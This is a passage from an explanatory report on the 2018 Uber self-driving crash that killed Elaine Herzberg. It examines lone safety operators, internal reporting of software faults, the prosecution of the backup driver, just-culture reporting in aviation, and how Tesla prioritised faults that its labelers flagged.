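In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person and replaced the laptop with the tablet. While the car was moving, the tablet displayed the route and the car's progress along it, so a lone operator apparently had no way to check how the software was classifying an object. Operators also had to watch for diagnostic messages, but the NTSB found that there were none at the time of the crash, even though the software was repeatedly changing its classification of Herzberg. The system treated this as normal operation, so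 even an operator who watched the screen constantly would have seen no sign of the fault.

Uber told the NTSB that switching from two operators per car to one was an operational decision that allowed it to put more test cars on the road, and that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person. Some employees heard instead that the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, but Uber denies that cost was a factor. The switch meant the same number of operators could keep twice as many cars running. Former employees remember leaders urging them to "crush miles", and by late 2017 Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week.

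People inside the division had doubts about the change when it happened. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that a solo driver would typically test only more mature software, partly because it needs fewer takeovers. He described his colleagues in training as "very uneasy". One software engineer told Business Insider that logging and tagging was like watching a phone for an estimated 10 to 15% of the time, which would mean looking away from the road for six to nine minutes in each hour of driving.

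Lina Karam, a professor of computer engineering at Arizona State University, made the same objection after the crash. She told KJZZ (2018) that Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking because it relied on an attentive operator, but required that operator to monitor data, which "requires them to be inattentive". The NTSB reached a similar conclusion. The tablet made each entry easier, but the lone operator had more to do than before and no longer had a partner who might notice a hazard or remind them to watch the road.

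Uber then began to depend even more on the operator's attention. In November 2017, according to Business Insider, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They argued that such manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve. Their argument had some basis, since a car that brakes hard for a false alarm can cause a crash. But they were assuming that the operator would be alert, even though Uber had just given the operator a second job.

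### Whether reports about jaywalkers reached the engineers

Vasquez and other operators told NTSB investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians while the cars were driving themselves. The analysis later in the NTSB's report uses the word "occasionally", which affects how many reports one should expect. Uber's cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, so even if only one trip in 1,000 had involved a jaywalker, operators would have had about 50 such encounters on that route, and Uber tested on four others in the Tempe area. Yet the software's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

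Operators may have had few problems with jaywalkers to report, rather than reporting them and being ignored by engineers. The software did not assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, but it could still predict that she would cross, from her speed and direction, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. In many encounters the car may have slowed down in good time, and the operator would have seen nothing unusual to tag. The software failed with Herzberg because it never classified her as a pedestrian and its label for her kept changing. An operator would have learned of such a failure only when the person was in the car's way, so fifty encounters with jaywalkers might have produced a handful of useful tags, or none.

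Neither the NTSB operations report nor the NTSB report on the automation gives the number of tags, the share that concerned pedestrians or the names of the teams that read them. Uber's head of system safety belonged to the group behind the operations report, so investigators could presumably have asked for such figures.

The reviews after the crash offer only hints. An outside consultancy advised the head of the division to set up "additional communications and feedback mechanisms", which suggests the consultancy found the existing ones inadequate. But this advice covered the whole division and may have had little to do with tags. Uber's internal audit made a recommendation under the heading "Testing & Triage", but it called for requiring track and offline tests before cars went on the road.

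Engineers could have learned that people jaywalk without operators' tags, however. Uber's own training course used motorised dummies on a closed track to prepare operators for jaywalkers, although another part of the division had not designed the car to expect them. The employees who spoke to Business Insider all said that engineers knew the software had trouble recognising pedestrians and other objects or predicting their paths. But they spoke anonymously after a death, and hindsight may have affected their accounts. The training course is better evidence because it existed before the crash.

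An engineer who worked closely with the head of the division described the same disconnect to Business Insider. The engineer said one team would not know that another had disabled a feature, that a feature had failed on the track, or that drivers were saying a car performed badly. If that is accurate, a report could reach one engineer without reaching the one who needed it.

Uber's priorities may also have influenced which problems got attention first. In November 2017 a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. A sudden stop for a shadow would count as one, but a passenger would not notice if the software mislabelled a pedestrian who then waited for the car to pass. Even a conscientious triage team working to that target would probably have put sudden stops for tree branches ahead of mislabelled jaywalkers.

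So people who could have fixed the weakness in predicting pedestrians' paths had very likely learned of it. It is unknown whether even one operator's tag helped them do so.

### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed a much broader warning to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the division, and to Thomason and five other executives and lawyers. The Information, which first reported the email, describes Miller as a manager in the testing-operations group, while Wired says he worked in Uber's self-driving truck division. Miller warned that the software was dangerous, that backup drivers lacked proper training and that some kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes. He wrote that cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology. He urged Uber to put a second operator back in every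 car and to cut the fleet dramatically.

Miller's email is the clearest documented case of a safety warning reaching the top of the division before the crash. But Miller was a manager, not a frontline monitor, and he wrote mostly about his concerns with how Uber ran the programme, not to report an anomaly.

His figure is much higher than the official one, but his is for damage to cars and the official one is for crashes and incidents. Sherman (2018) quotes him as saying that in February a car was "damaged nearly every other day", or about 14 times that month. The NTSB found 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month.

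The NTSB's figure of 37 covers only cars in autonomous mode and leaves out the fatal crash. In 33 cases another vehicle hit Uber's car, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. In two more, a passing pedestrian damaged Uber's car while it was stopped. Uber's cars struck something in only two cases. One hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane, and the other hit a parked car after the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

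Miller counted damage, and the passages that became public do not limit his count to cars that were driving themselves. His total could therefore include a kerb scrape by an operator who was driving manually, which the NTSB's would not. Kerb strikes were familiar enough that Uber's disciplinary policy used one as its example of a minor infraction.

Miller's figures are also rough. He wrote that the cars shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". If they hit something every other day at that rate, the fleet was driving 7,500 miles a day. Uber claimed 84,000 miles a week in late 2017, which is 12,000 a day. Either the fleet was driving less by February or Miller used "damaged" and "hitting things" for different sets of events.

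Neither count includes near misses, such as a car failing to notice a pedestrian who then jumped back. The tags existed to record these incidents. The NTSB's breakdown may also hide some faults. Some of the 25 rear-end crashes could have happened because a test car stopped abruptly for a shadow, but the breakdown does not give their causes.

Business Insider had earlier described a similar email to Meyhofer, sent a couple of days before the crash by "one of the lead safety drivers". This may be a slightly inaccurate description of Miller's message, or a separate warning from someone who worked in the cars. The drivers complained about long hours and too little guidance on what to test and watch for, but they objected mainly to working alone. A former engineer said drivers felt that "their feedback was not changing anything".

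Several people told Business Insider that Meyhofer became frustrated with people he regarded as naysayers. Others described him as well-meaning and out of his depth. Five days is a short time to reorganise a test programme, and the crash alone does not prove that the recipients had dismissed the email. They could, however, have grounded some of the cars while they considered it. Uber later told The Information that it would resume road tests only after making key safety improvements and receiving Pennsylvania's authorisation, but it did not say in that reply what the recipients had done in those five days.

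Nobody independent of the test programme was responsible for the warning about crew size, either. Uber's division had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, so anyone who thought the test programme was unsafe would have had to convince the person running it.

### What changed after Herzberg's death

Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on 20 December 2018. The NTSB describes extensive changes.

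| | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | One operator, who watched the road and tagged | Two operators, with the one in the passenger seat tagging |
| Jaywalkers | Software never assigned the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk | Software could assign that goal |
| Objects with a new label | Software disregarded their earlier positions | Software kept using their earlier positions |
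| Emergency braking | One-second suppression, and no hard braking just to soften an impact | No suppression, and hard braking even if a crash was unavoidable |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Off while the car drove itself | On |
| Checks on operators' attention | Infrequent reviews of video | A camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor |
| Safety concerns | No dedicated channel | "Concern reporting", open to any employee |
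| Test area | Public roads in several cities, at up to 45 mph | A one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph |

Uber also raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 to 20 m/s³. This cut the time the car needed to reach its old maximum braking from 1.4 seconds to 0.35. Under the old limit, the car could not have reached full braking in the 1.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg, even without the one-second suppression.

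Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Both companies were simulating a crash they already knew about, and Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but the results suggest that the necessary fixes were feasible.

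Before the crash, Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's braking incompatible with Uber's system, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Uber then moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which commands would take priority. By December the two systems were running together.

According to the NTSB, Uber had planned some technical and operational changes before the death, and the new version combined these with lessons from the reviews and the investigation. The NTSB does not identify which changes were already planned, so a fix for jaywalkers may have been among them. Business Insider reports that the division had already hired a respected simulation engineer in February, after engineers complained that its simulation was poor.

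The return to two operators is easier to interpret because Uber had deliberately abandoned that arrangement a few months earlier. Miller's email had given executives the arguments for both of his proposals, but Uber adopted them only after the fatal crash, when it put the cars back on the road. The second change was more drastic than he had asked for.

Three changes affected reporting. A second person tagged events so that the driver could keep watching the road. Uber also set up a core team to strengthen the link between development and testing, where employees had said information got lost. "Concern reporting" gave employees a recognised way to raise complaints like Miller's, but they could only request a halt to testing, so its value depended on who responded. Uber's reorganisation helped here by moving operational safety out of the operations department and into a new safety department.

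In its six recommendations, the NTSB did not ask any developer to show what it does with its operators' reports. Its only recommendation to Uber was to complete its safety management system, a formal method for finding and controlling risks. Such a system would normally include regular checks for new hazards, and tags would be an obvious source of information for those checks. Uber expected to need four or five years to put the system fully in place.

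### How the three views fare

Operators and at least one manager objected to specific conditions. Some of these objections reached executives, who left the conditions in place until after the crash, which strongly supports the workers' view on this point. Production pressure is a plausible reason, since some employees earned bonuses for hitting milestones quickly. However, Uber told Business Insider that only a few people had received the bonuses and that it had since abolished them.

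Uber also admitted in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". The division had judged its cars partly by how far they drove without human help, which can make operators reluctant to take over. Reluctant operators would also have filed fewer reports, because the tablet prompted them to rate how serious an event had been only after a takeover.

Other parts of the workers' view fit Uber less well. Its operators were employees with full benefits who earned about $20 to $24 an hour, compared with a median of $15 among the data workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. They had regular debriefs, and one of them, Flavio Beltran, told Wired that it was one of the best jobs he had ever had. Three former operators, however, described the work environment as arduous, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Still, layers of contractors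 and unpaid writing time cannot explain what went wrong at Uber, where better pay and a friendly supervisor did not guarantee that a report would change anything.

The human-factors view explains the final minutes better. Uber relied on one person to watch a familiar route for hours, and she stopped watching. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But Uber had chosen these conditions and removed the colleague who might have noticed. Human-factors specialists would also point out that the decisive error was in the car's data. An operator can't see the software change an object's label. Software could have searched old logs for objects whose labels kept changing, but an engineer would have had to suspect the problem first.

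The triage meetings lend some support to the developers' view, because they show that problems from the road reached senior people in bulk. If most of those problems began as operators' tags, Uber's operators had more influence than they realised. But the only example the employees gave in any detail was a frequent and conspicuous nuisance, which is the kind of fault that aggregation handles best. An undetected weakness in predicting where a pedestrian will walk is nearly the opposite kind of fault. Uber could have tested its reporting system by counting how often operators had pressed "Critical" for someone crossing outside a crosswalk and checking what its engineers had done each time. No such count appears in the NTSB's reports on the crash.

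## The prosecution of the backup driver and what blame does to reporting

Herzberg's death led to one criminal case, against Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, more than five years after the crash. People who monitor AI systems for a living could conclude from the case that they should be careful about what they write down and admit. Uber's operators already had reason to be careful, because the company had dismissed several of them for using their phones, including one who had reported himself.

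### From the crash to the indictment

On the night of the crash, Officer Kyle Loehr read Vasquez her rights but told her he did not expect a criminal case, and she kept answering his questions. Tempe's police chief then told a newspaper that the collision would have been hard to avoid and that Uber "would likely not be at fault", according to Wired. But by the end of the next day, police had a search warrant for Vasquez's phones that listed vehicular manslaughter as the suspected crime.

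Vasquez first told police that only her work phone had been in the car, but then handed over a personal phone as well. Police requested records from Netflix, YouTube and Hulu. Netflix and YouTube found nothing from the hours around the crash. In late May 2018 Hulu's lawyers reported that the personal phone had begun streaming *The Voice*, a talent show, after 9:16 p.m., about when the car reached the start of its route. The stream stopped at 9:59, a minute after the crash. Police calculated that an operator watching the road could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg.

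The Maricopa County Attorney's Office would normally have decided on charges, but it had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Because of this conflict of interest, Yavapai County reviewed the case instead. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. Without Uber as a possible defendant, there was no longer a conflict, so she sent the case back to Maricopa County.

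Polk also thought the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". The analysis was unlikely to help Vasquez, because NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found it considerably easier to see there than the video suggested.

In August 2020, Maricopa County prosecutors presented their evidence to a grand jury, which indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide with a dangerous instrument. The charge carried four to eight years in prison. She pleaded not guilty, and the court scheduled a trial for February 2021, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). The court repeatedly postponed the trial, which never took place.

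### The arguments for and against Vasquez

Nieman Storyboard's *Reconstructing a murky maze of blame*, an annotated reprint of the Wired article, includes comments on the case by Michael Piccarreta, a defence lawyer and former head of the state bar who was not involved in it. He explained that ordinary carelessness is not enough for negligent homicide in Arizona, which requires a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would have taken.

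The prosecution treated Vasquez as a distracted driver, and it had a good deal of evidence. The NTSB found that she looked toward the bottom of the centre console 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds, long enough for a car to travel about 350 feet at 35 mph. Arizona law forbids drivers to view television images. Uber banned phones, taught the ban in the first week of training, and hung a poster about it in the garage. Its procedures required operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

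Vasquez's statements made her position worse. She claimed to have been using Uber's tablet, but its data contradicted her. She also told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, but the camera inside the car had recorded her putting a phone in the console before the drive.

In 2021 two new lawyers, whom Uber was not paying, gave a different account. They conceded that Vasquez was streaming the show but argued that she was only listening to it, which they said Uber allowed. According to Nieman Storyboard, they said the phone in the console was her work phone, which did not have Hulu on it, and that she was using it to read company messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. They argued that her personal phone was on the passenger seat, where the video shows her reaching after the crash to call the emergency services.

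This account fits that part of the video but contradicts what Vasquez had told the NTSB. The police reports and the NTSB's interview notes give no sign that she mentioned Slack. She gave both interviews before the Hulu records became public, so she may have had no reason yet to explain which phone was which. Or she may have offered the explanation later because she needed one.

The defence maintained that lone operators had to follow Slack in real time, but several former employees said that these operators were supposed to check it on breaks or after pulling over. Barentine, the operators' trainer, said that watching the alerts had been the second operator's job until Uber removed that role from the car. If Vasquez really was reading Slack, her employer's messages distracted her, and prosecutors were charging her over a task that Uber had once given to a second operator.

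Vasquez's lawyers also argued that jurors should compare her with a reasonable operator of a self-driving Uber instead of a reasonable driver, and cited the NTSB's finding on automation complacency. They pointed to Herzberg's drug use and her decision to cross where signs prohibited it. They also objected that Uber had worked closely with the police while it had an interest in shifting liability onto its employee. Uber's staff had helped officers find the relevant footage, and Uber had analysed the car's data. Tempe's former police chief rejected the suggestion that the department would favour a relationship over evidence.

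The defence said the grand jury had heard that Vasquez was watching television but had heard nothing about automation complacency or the decisions by Uber that made a death more likely. Her lawyers asked for a new grand jury, and the court refused in February 2022.

### The plea and the sentence

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and on 28 July 2023 Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. It does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. A reckless defendant knew of a risk and disregarded it, whereas negligent homicide covers people who failed to notice the risk. On paper, Vasquez therefore admitted to a less serious crime than negligent homicide but a more blameworthy state of mind. Since both sides in a plea bargain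 are mainly negotiating over the sentence, her plea is weak evidence of what she was thinking that night.

Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) left the offence "undesignated", meaning the court would decide later whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour. Until then it counted as a misdemeanour for most purposes, but as a felony for others, such as gun ownership and use as a prior conviction in a later case. Riess and Sottile reported for CNN that the court would make it a misdemeanour only if Vasquez successfully completed her sentence.

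Her probation was due to end in late July 2026, but there appears to be no public report or order confirming that it did. Even after probation ends, the offence becomes a misdemeanour only if the court issues a further order. No such order appears to be public either, so the offence's current classification is uncertain.

### The moral crumple zone

Many people have applied the term "moral crumple zone" to this case. It was coined by Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation. A car's crumple zone deforms in a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447,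 in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic while the pilots had unreliable speed readings. Public discussion afterwards concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

Piccarreta's explanation of why Uber faced no charges closely resembles Elish's idea. He said the company was "one step removed" from the death and had a built-in defence, because it had put a human in the car to avoid crashes. By this reasoning, the safety operator gives the company legal protection as well as protecting pedestrians. Piccarreta allowed an exception for a company that knew a death would happen and didn't care. Robbie Miller's email to executives five days before the death might have been relevant to that exception, but Polk did not explain her decision, so nobody outside her office can tell whether she considered the email.

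Green reaches a similar position by asking who had the best opportunity to prevent the death, judged by time and knowledge. Uber had months to plan its tests and knew that people monitor automation poorly, whereas Vasquez had a few seconds. He argues that safety agencies tend to name the last event before a crash as its cause and list everything earlier as a contributing factor. That last event is usually something an operator did or failed to do. He concludes that prosecutors should not have charged Vasquez, partly because some normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg. But that reason is open to dispute, since both the police and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

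The most serious objection to calling Vasquez a crumple zone is that, on the prosecution's evidence, she broke a clear rule she could easily have followed. She only had to leave her phone alone, while the Air France pilots had to interpret confusing instruments in an emergency. Automation complacency may explain why her attention wandered, or why she felt safe enough to look away, but it doesn't explain starting a television show. The NTSB itself called her longest glance "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Some of her former colleagues were harsher. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had dismissed for taking a photo at work, refused to compare his own lapse with hers.

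Vasquez could have been at fault and still have taken blame that belonged to others. Elish's idea is most useful for asking who escaped the consequences, and Uber escaped some of them but not all. It settled with Herzberg's family, lost its permission to test in Arizona and laid off nearly 300 people in Tempe. The NTSB devoted much of its report to the company's safety culture. But a month after Polk's decision, investors put $1 billion into the self-driving division, and some employees were surprised that no leader had lost a job over the death. Only Vasquez faced prison, and Barentine told Wired that he felt shame when he heard about the charge, because "we owed Rafaela better oversight and support".

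### How Uber treated operators who broke the phone rule

Uber classed phone use while operating a vehicle as a "critical" infraction, for which the penalty was dismissal. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken the rule, according to the NTSB. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The policy, as the NTSB describes it, does not explain why nine kept their jobs, and an operator thinking of confessing could not have known whether to expect dismissal or retraining.

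It is impossible to tell from these 18 cases how common phone use was, because Uber recorded only the checks that found an infraction. Eighteen cases would mean phone use was widespread if managers had looked at 100 recordings, but rare if they had looked at 10,000. The checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible infraction, so managers were relying on operators to report themselves and each other.

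Uber encouraged both. One supervisor told Wired that nearly everyone on the team was trying to preserve the programme, which gave operators a reason to report careless colleagues. But the switch to lone operators removed the colleague most likely to notice an operator using a phone. After that, other operators could notice only by chance, as when a colleague drove past and looked at Beltran just as he was photographing a plane's contrail. No colleague ever reported Vasquez, and her supervisor told investigators that he had never reviewed a video of her at work.

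Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in a car and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of himself still typing as the car drove away, which he did not remember doing. "My eyes did go to my phone a lot more than I realized," he told Wired. The managers fired him, saying they had to set an example. He may have been one of the nine, though Wired does not say so.

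The company had a reason for this, since a distracted operator in a two-ton test car can kill someone, and a rule without penalties would have persuaded few people to put their phones away. But Caplinger's video also pointed to a risk in the new staffing arrangement. A trained operator had lost track of his own behaviour on his first day without a partner, and was honest enough to come forward. Both he and Beltran said they would never have taken their photos if a second person had still been in the car. Managers could have treated their cases as early evidence about lone operators. By dismissing the two men, the company lost the people who could have explained the problem, and there is no indication that anyone passed the evidence to the people who had decided on the crew size.

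A calculation shows why an operator in Caplinger's position would normally stay silent. Suppose that managers have a 2% chance, an invented figure, of discovering the phone use without a confession, and that they dismiss half of the people they catch, as Uber did. An operator who stays silent then has a 1% risk of dismissal. Confessing raises the risk to 50% if managers treat people who confess like everyone else. Confessing would be safer only if the company dismissed fewer than one in 100 of the people who came forward, or caught almost everybody who didn't.

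After the crash, Uber installed cameras to catch more inattentive operators, and told the NTSB it used them for coaching. This made Uber less dependent on operators admitting they had been inattentive, but a camera can't record why an operator looked away or whether she had noticed the car doing something odd a moment earlier.

Fear of punishment for phone use could also suppress reports about the software. Suppose an operator glances at a message, looks up to find the car heading for a cyclist it has failed to recognise, and grabs the wheel in time. Tagging the event would draw attention to a dangerous fault, but also to the inward-facing camera's footage of her looking at her phone. She could protect herself by leaving the event untagged. The developer would then lose reports of cases where both the software and the operator had failed, which are the cases most like the Tempe crash. There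 is no direct evidence that Uber's operators left events untagged for this reason.

In February 2018, Uber sent supervisors a memo reminding them that tired operators should go home if necessary, without being disciplined. An operator who admitted to being exhausted was therefore better protected than one who admitted to looking at a phone, although both were admitting to a lapse of attention or the risk of one.

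### Just culture

In what safety specialists call a just culture, people can report honest errors without punishment, but employers and courts still punish recklessness. The psychologist James Reason, who popularised the idea in the 1990s, argued that workers would not find a blanket amnesty credible, because most people want an employer to act against colleagues who endanger others. Beltran's comments about Vasquez suggest that he felt this way.

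The difficult cases lie between error and recklessness. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, calls them "at-risk behaviour". People drift into a risky habit because it saves effort and nothing bad happens, until they no longer see the risk. Marx recommends coaching such people and changing the conditions that encourage the habit. Caplinger's case fits this description fairly well, and the retraining Uber gave nine other operators was close to what Marx recommends.

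Reason also recommended a substitution test, in which managers ask whether others with the same training would have acted similarly in the same situation. If they would, punishing one person will not solve the problem. Vasquez's lawyers made much the same argument when they asked for her to be compared with other operators instead of ordinary drivers. The result of the test depends on whether she was reading work messages or watching a television show, which no court settled. Many lone operators might have glanced at work messages that arrived while the car was moving, but presumably far fewer would have watched a show. A manager who believed the prosecution's evidence could call that reckless without abandoning just culture.

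### What aviation does with confessions

The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice followed a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington struck a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it, and United alerted its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

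The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running it in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA accounts of what went wrong, with their names and contact details on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read each account and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip, date-stamped as proof of filing, and remove other identifying details from the account. Many accounts go into a public database. If one describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but cannot order a repair.

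Confidentiality protects the report, and FAA rules bar the agency from using it as evidence against the reporter. A separate and more limited immunity applies if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, for example from radar. It can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
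- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and
- the person filed the report within ten days.

Reports of accidents and crimes get neither kind of protection, and NASA passes them on with the names attached.

These rules would not have helped Vasquez, since her case involved a fatal accident. Caplinger would probably not have qualified for the immunity either, because he took his photo on purpose. But he would have benefited from confidentiality, because under a similar system Uber would have learned that an operator had used a phone on his first day alone, but not which operator.

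| | Uber's phone rule before the crash | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a confession | Managers who can dismiss the reporter | NASA, which cannot punish the reporter |
| Reporter's name | Known to managers | Removed after analysts have asked their questions |
| Penalty | Retraining or dismissal | None based on the report, and often none if the FAA finds out separately |
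| Who else learns of the problem | No known route beyond management | Anyone who reads the public database |

Such a system would be harder to run for a single test programme, because a manager with a small workforce and a log of every trip could often work out who had written an anonymous account. The aviation system also protects people from the regulator but not from their employers, who can still discipline a pilot if they learn of a mistake. Many US airlines have separate agreements with unions and the FAA to cover discipline by employers.

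The system has received more than two million reports since 1976, including roughly 100,000 a year recently. This volume suggests that people trust it. But some people report mainly to get the immunity, so the reports overrepresent mistakes that the FAA might have noticed anyway. NASA does not verify most accounts, and it warns users that the number of reports about a hazard does not show how often the hazard occurs.

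It is harder to show that the system prevents accidents. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but airlines also adopted better cockpit equipment and training in that time. The TWA crash that led to the reporting system also led the FAA to require devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, which could also explain later improvements. Individual alerts have led to fixes to runway signs, charts and equipment. These fixes are good evidence that reports can cause change, but they don't show how many crashes would otherwise have happened.

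More direct evidence that legal protection increases reporting comes from Denmark, which changed its law in 2001 to give air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment. They filed 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 in the year before the change, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an aviation industry working group. The same law made reporting compulsory, so the protection cannot explain the whole increase, and many of the 980 reports may have been trivial. Even so, the increase is so large that the controllers must previously have known about many incidents they did not report.

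### What the prosecution did to the flow of information

No published study appears to have measured whether Vasquez's prosecution changed what other safety operators report. A researcher would need to compare each company's tags per thousand miles before and after the indictment, and allow for software improvements, which also reduce tags. The Danish figures make a chilling effect plausible, but controllers, who have careers in a licensed profession, may respond to legal risk differently from test drivers. The case may also have led some operators to watch the road more carefully.

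The effect on Vasquez herself is clearer. She talked freely to the police on the night of the crash, but two days later her lawyer did not want her to answer questions. She did speak to the NTSB for three hours in April 2018, accompanied by one attorney paid by Uber and another representing Uber. Later she stopped seeing her therapist in case prosecutors subpoenaed the therapist. When she gave Wired's reporter a seven-hour interview in 2021, her lawyers allowed no questions about the case. She had spent months alone at night in a self-driving car, and people designing a safer job for operators could have learned a lot from her about how attention fails, but for years it was against her interests to tell them.

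Criminal investigators also uncovered facts that a confidential system might have missed. Police used search warrants to get the driver's Hulu records, and the NTSB relied on those records in its own analysis. A safety inquiry that depended entirely on voluntary accounts would have started from her statement that her personal phone was in her purse.

Concern about who would be blamed even led one insider to speak up. During the investigation, a technical program manager called Thomas Haubold, the lead detective, and talked for 48 minutes on a recorded line. According to Wired, the caller feared that Vasquez would take too much of the blame and that this would obscure the larger problem that Uber had ignored risks in its hurry to put cars on the road. He warned Haubold not to expect the company to be fully forthcoming and called it "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about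 responsibility".

Haubold listened to the caller for 48 minutes, but Wired concluded that the call seemed to have little impact, and Vasquez's lawyers complained that the grand jury never heard about it. Haubold's job was to investigate a possible crime by a driver, not to make the cars safer, and he had no authority over Uber's software or test programme.

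## How driving companies have handled labelers' and remote assistants' reports since then

The people who receive reports inside a driving company can usually get the software changed, unlike the detective in the Vasquez case. But they can't fix every fault at once, so somebody has to decide which to fix first. Former employees, lawyers and regulators have described some of these decisions at Tesla, Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company.

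### Which faults Tesla put first

In the May 2026 Reuters article on Tesla, reprinted in the insurance trade journal Carrier Management, the nine former labelers and one former engineer described cars that failed to pull over for emergency vehicles, crowded motorcyclists or hit animals without braking. Some cars did not slow down on freeway off-ramps, and one of these hit a concrete wall. Another drove into a construction zone and nearly struck workers. Two former employees had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second because the software had not recognised pedestrians in a crosswalk.

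| Fault | What Tesla did about it, according to former staff | Number who described this |
|---|---|---|
| Near-misses with pedestrians | Gave the clips to a dedicated team in Palo Alto | 3 |
| Trouble recognising school buses | Assigned specific teams | 5 |
| Mistakes shown in the news or on social media | Often launched new projects | 4 |
| Speeding | Treated it as a low priority | 5 |

Putting pedestrians and schoolchildren first makes sense, but the low priority for speeding is harder to justify because speed makes other faults more dangerous. One labeler saw a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so that car would have needed nearly six times the distance to brake to a stop that it would have needed at the limit. But Tesla had also introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max", and one employee said cars regularly exceeded limits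 by 20 to 30 mph after that. Engineers may have regarded some of this speeding as the result of a setting the customer had chosen. If so, more reports would not have helped, because the labelers and engineers disagreed about whether it was a fault.

Publicity also influenced what Tesla worked on. One project followed a social media video in which sunlight reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut the system down. Another followed news reports about cars that failed to stop at railroad crossings. It is unclear whether labelers had already escalated either problem. Managers can reasonably respond to publicity, since a fault that strangers film may be fairly common. But the public will probably never hear of a near-miss that only the car's cameras recorded, so a company that waits for publicity will neglect the faults that only its labelers see.

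Launch dates also affected the labelers' work. In the six months before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, it doubled its Utah labeling staff to about 300. Three former employees said the department worked mainly on making that launch go smoothly. Tesla had good reason to concentrate on the streets where it was about to test robotaxis. But much of this work was what Westrum calls a local fix, and it would have done little for customers using Full Self-Driving in other cities.

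Assigning a dedicated team to a fault did not always fix it. The former employees said the software still had trouble with school buses in recent months, and two said that each update improved some behaviours and worsened others. This supports the developers' argument for caution about acting on single reports.

Nine labelers are a small sample from a department of about 300 with high turnover. All nine had left Tesla, and they could not tell from their assigned clips how common each fault was. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. The interviews are fairly good evidence of how Tesla ranked speeding, but they do not establish what share of escalated problems it fixed.

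### How often remote assistants step in

Labelers see a fault after the drive, but a remote assistant can prevent or cause one during it. All seven companies in Senator Markey's inquiry, which also covered the robotaxi developers Motional, Nuro and Zoox, refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. Tesla's refusal is especially notable because its assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, as well as advise it.

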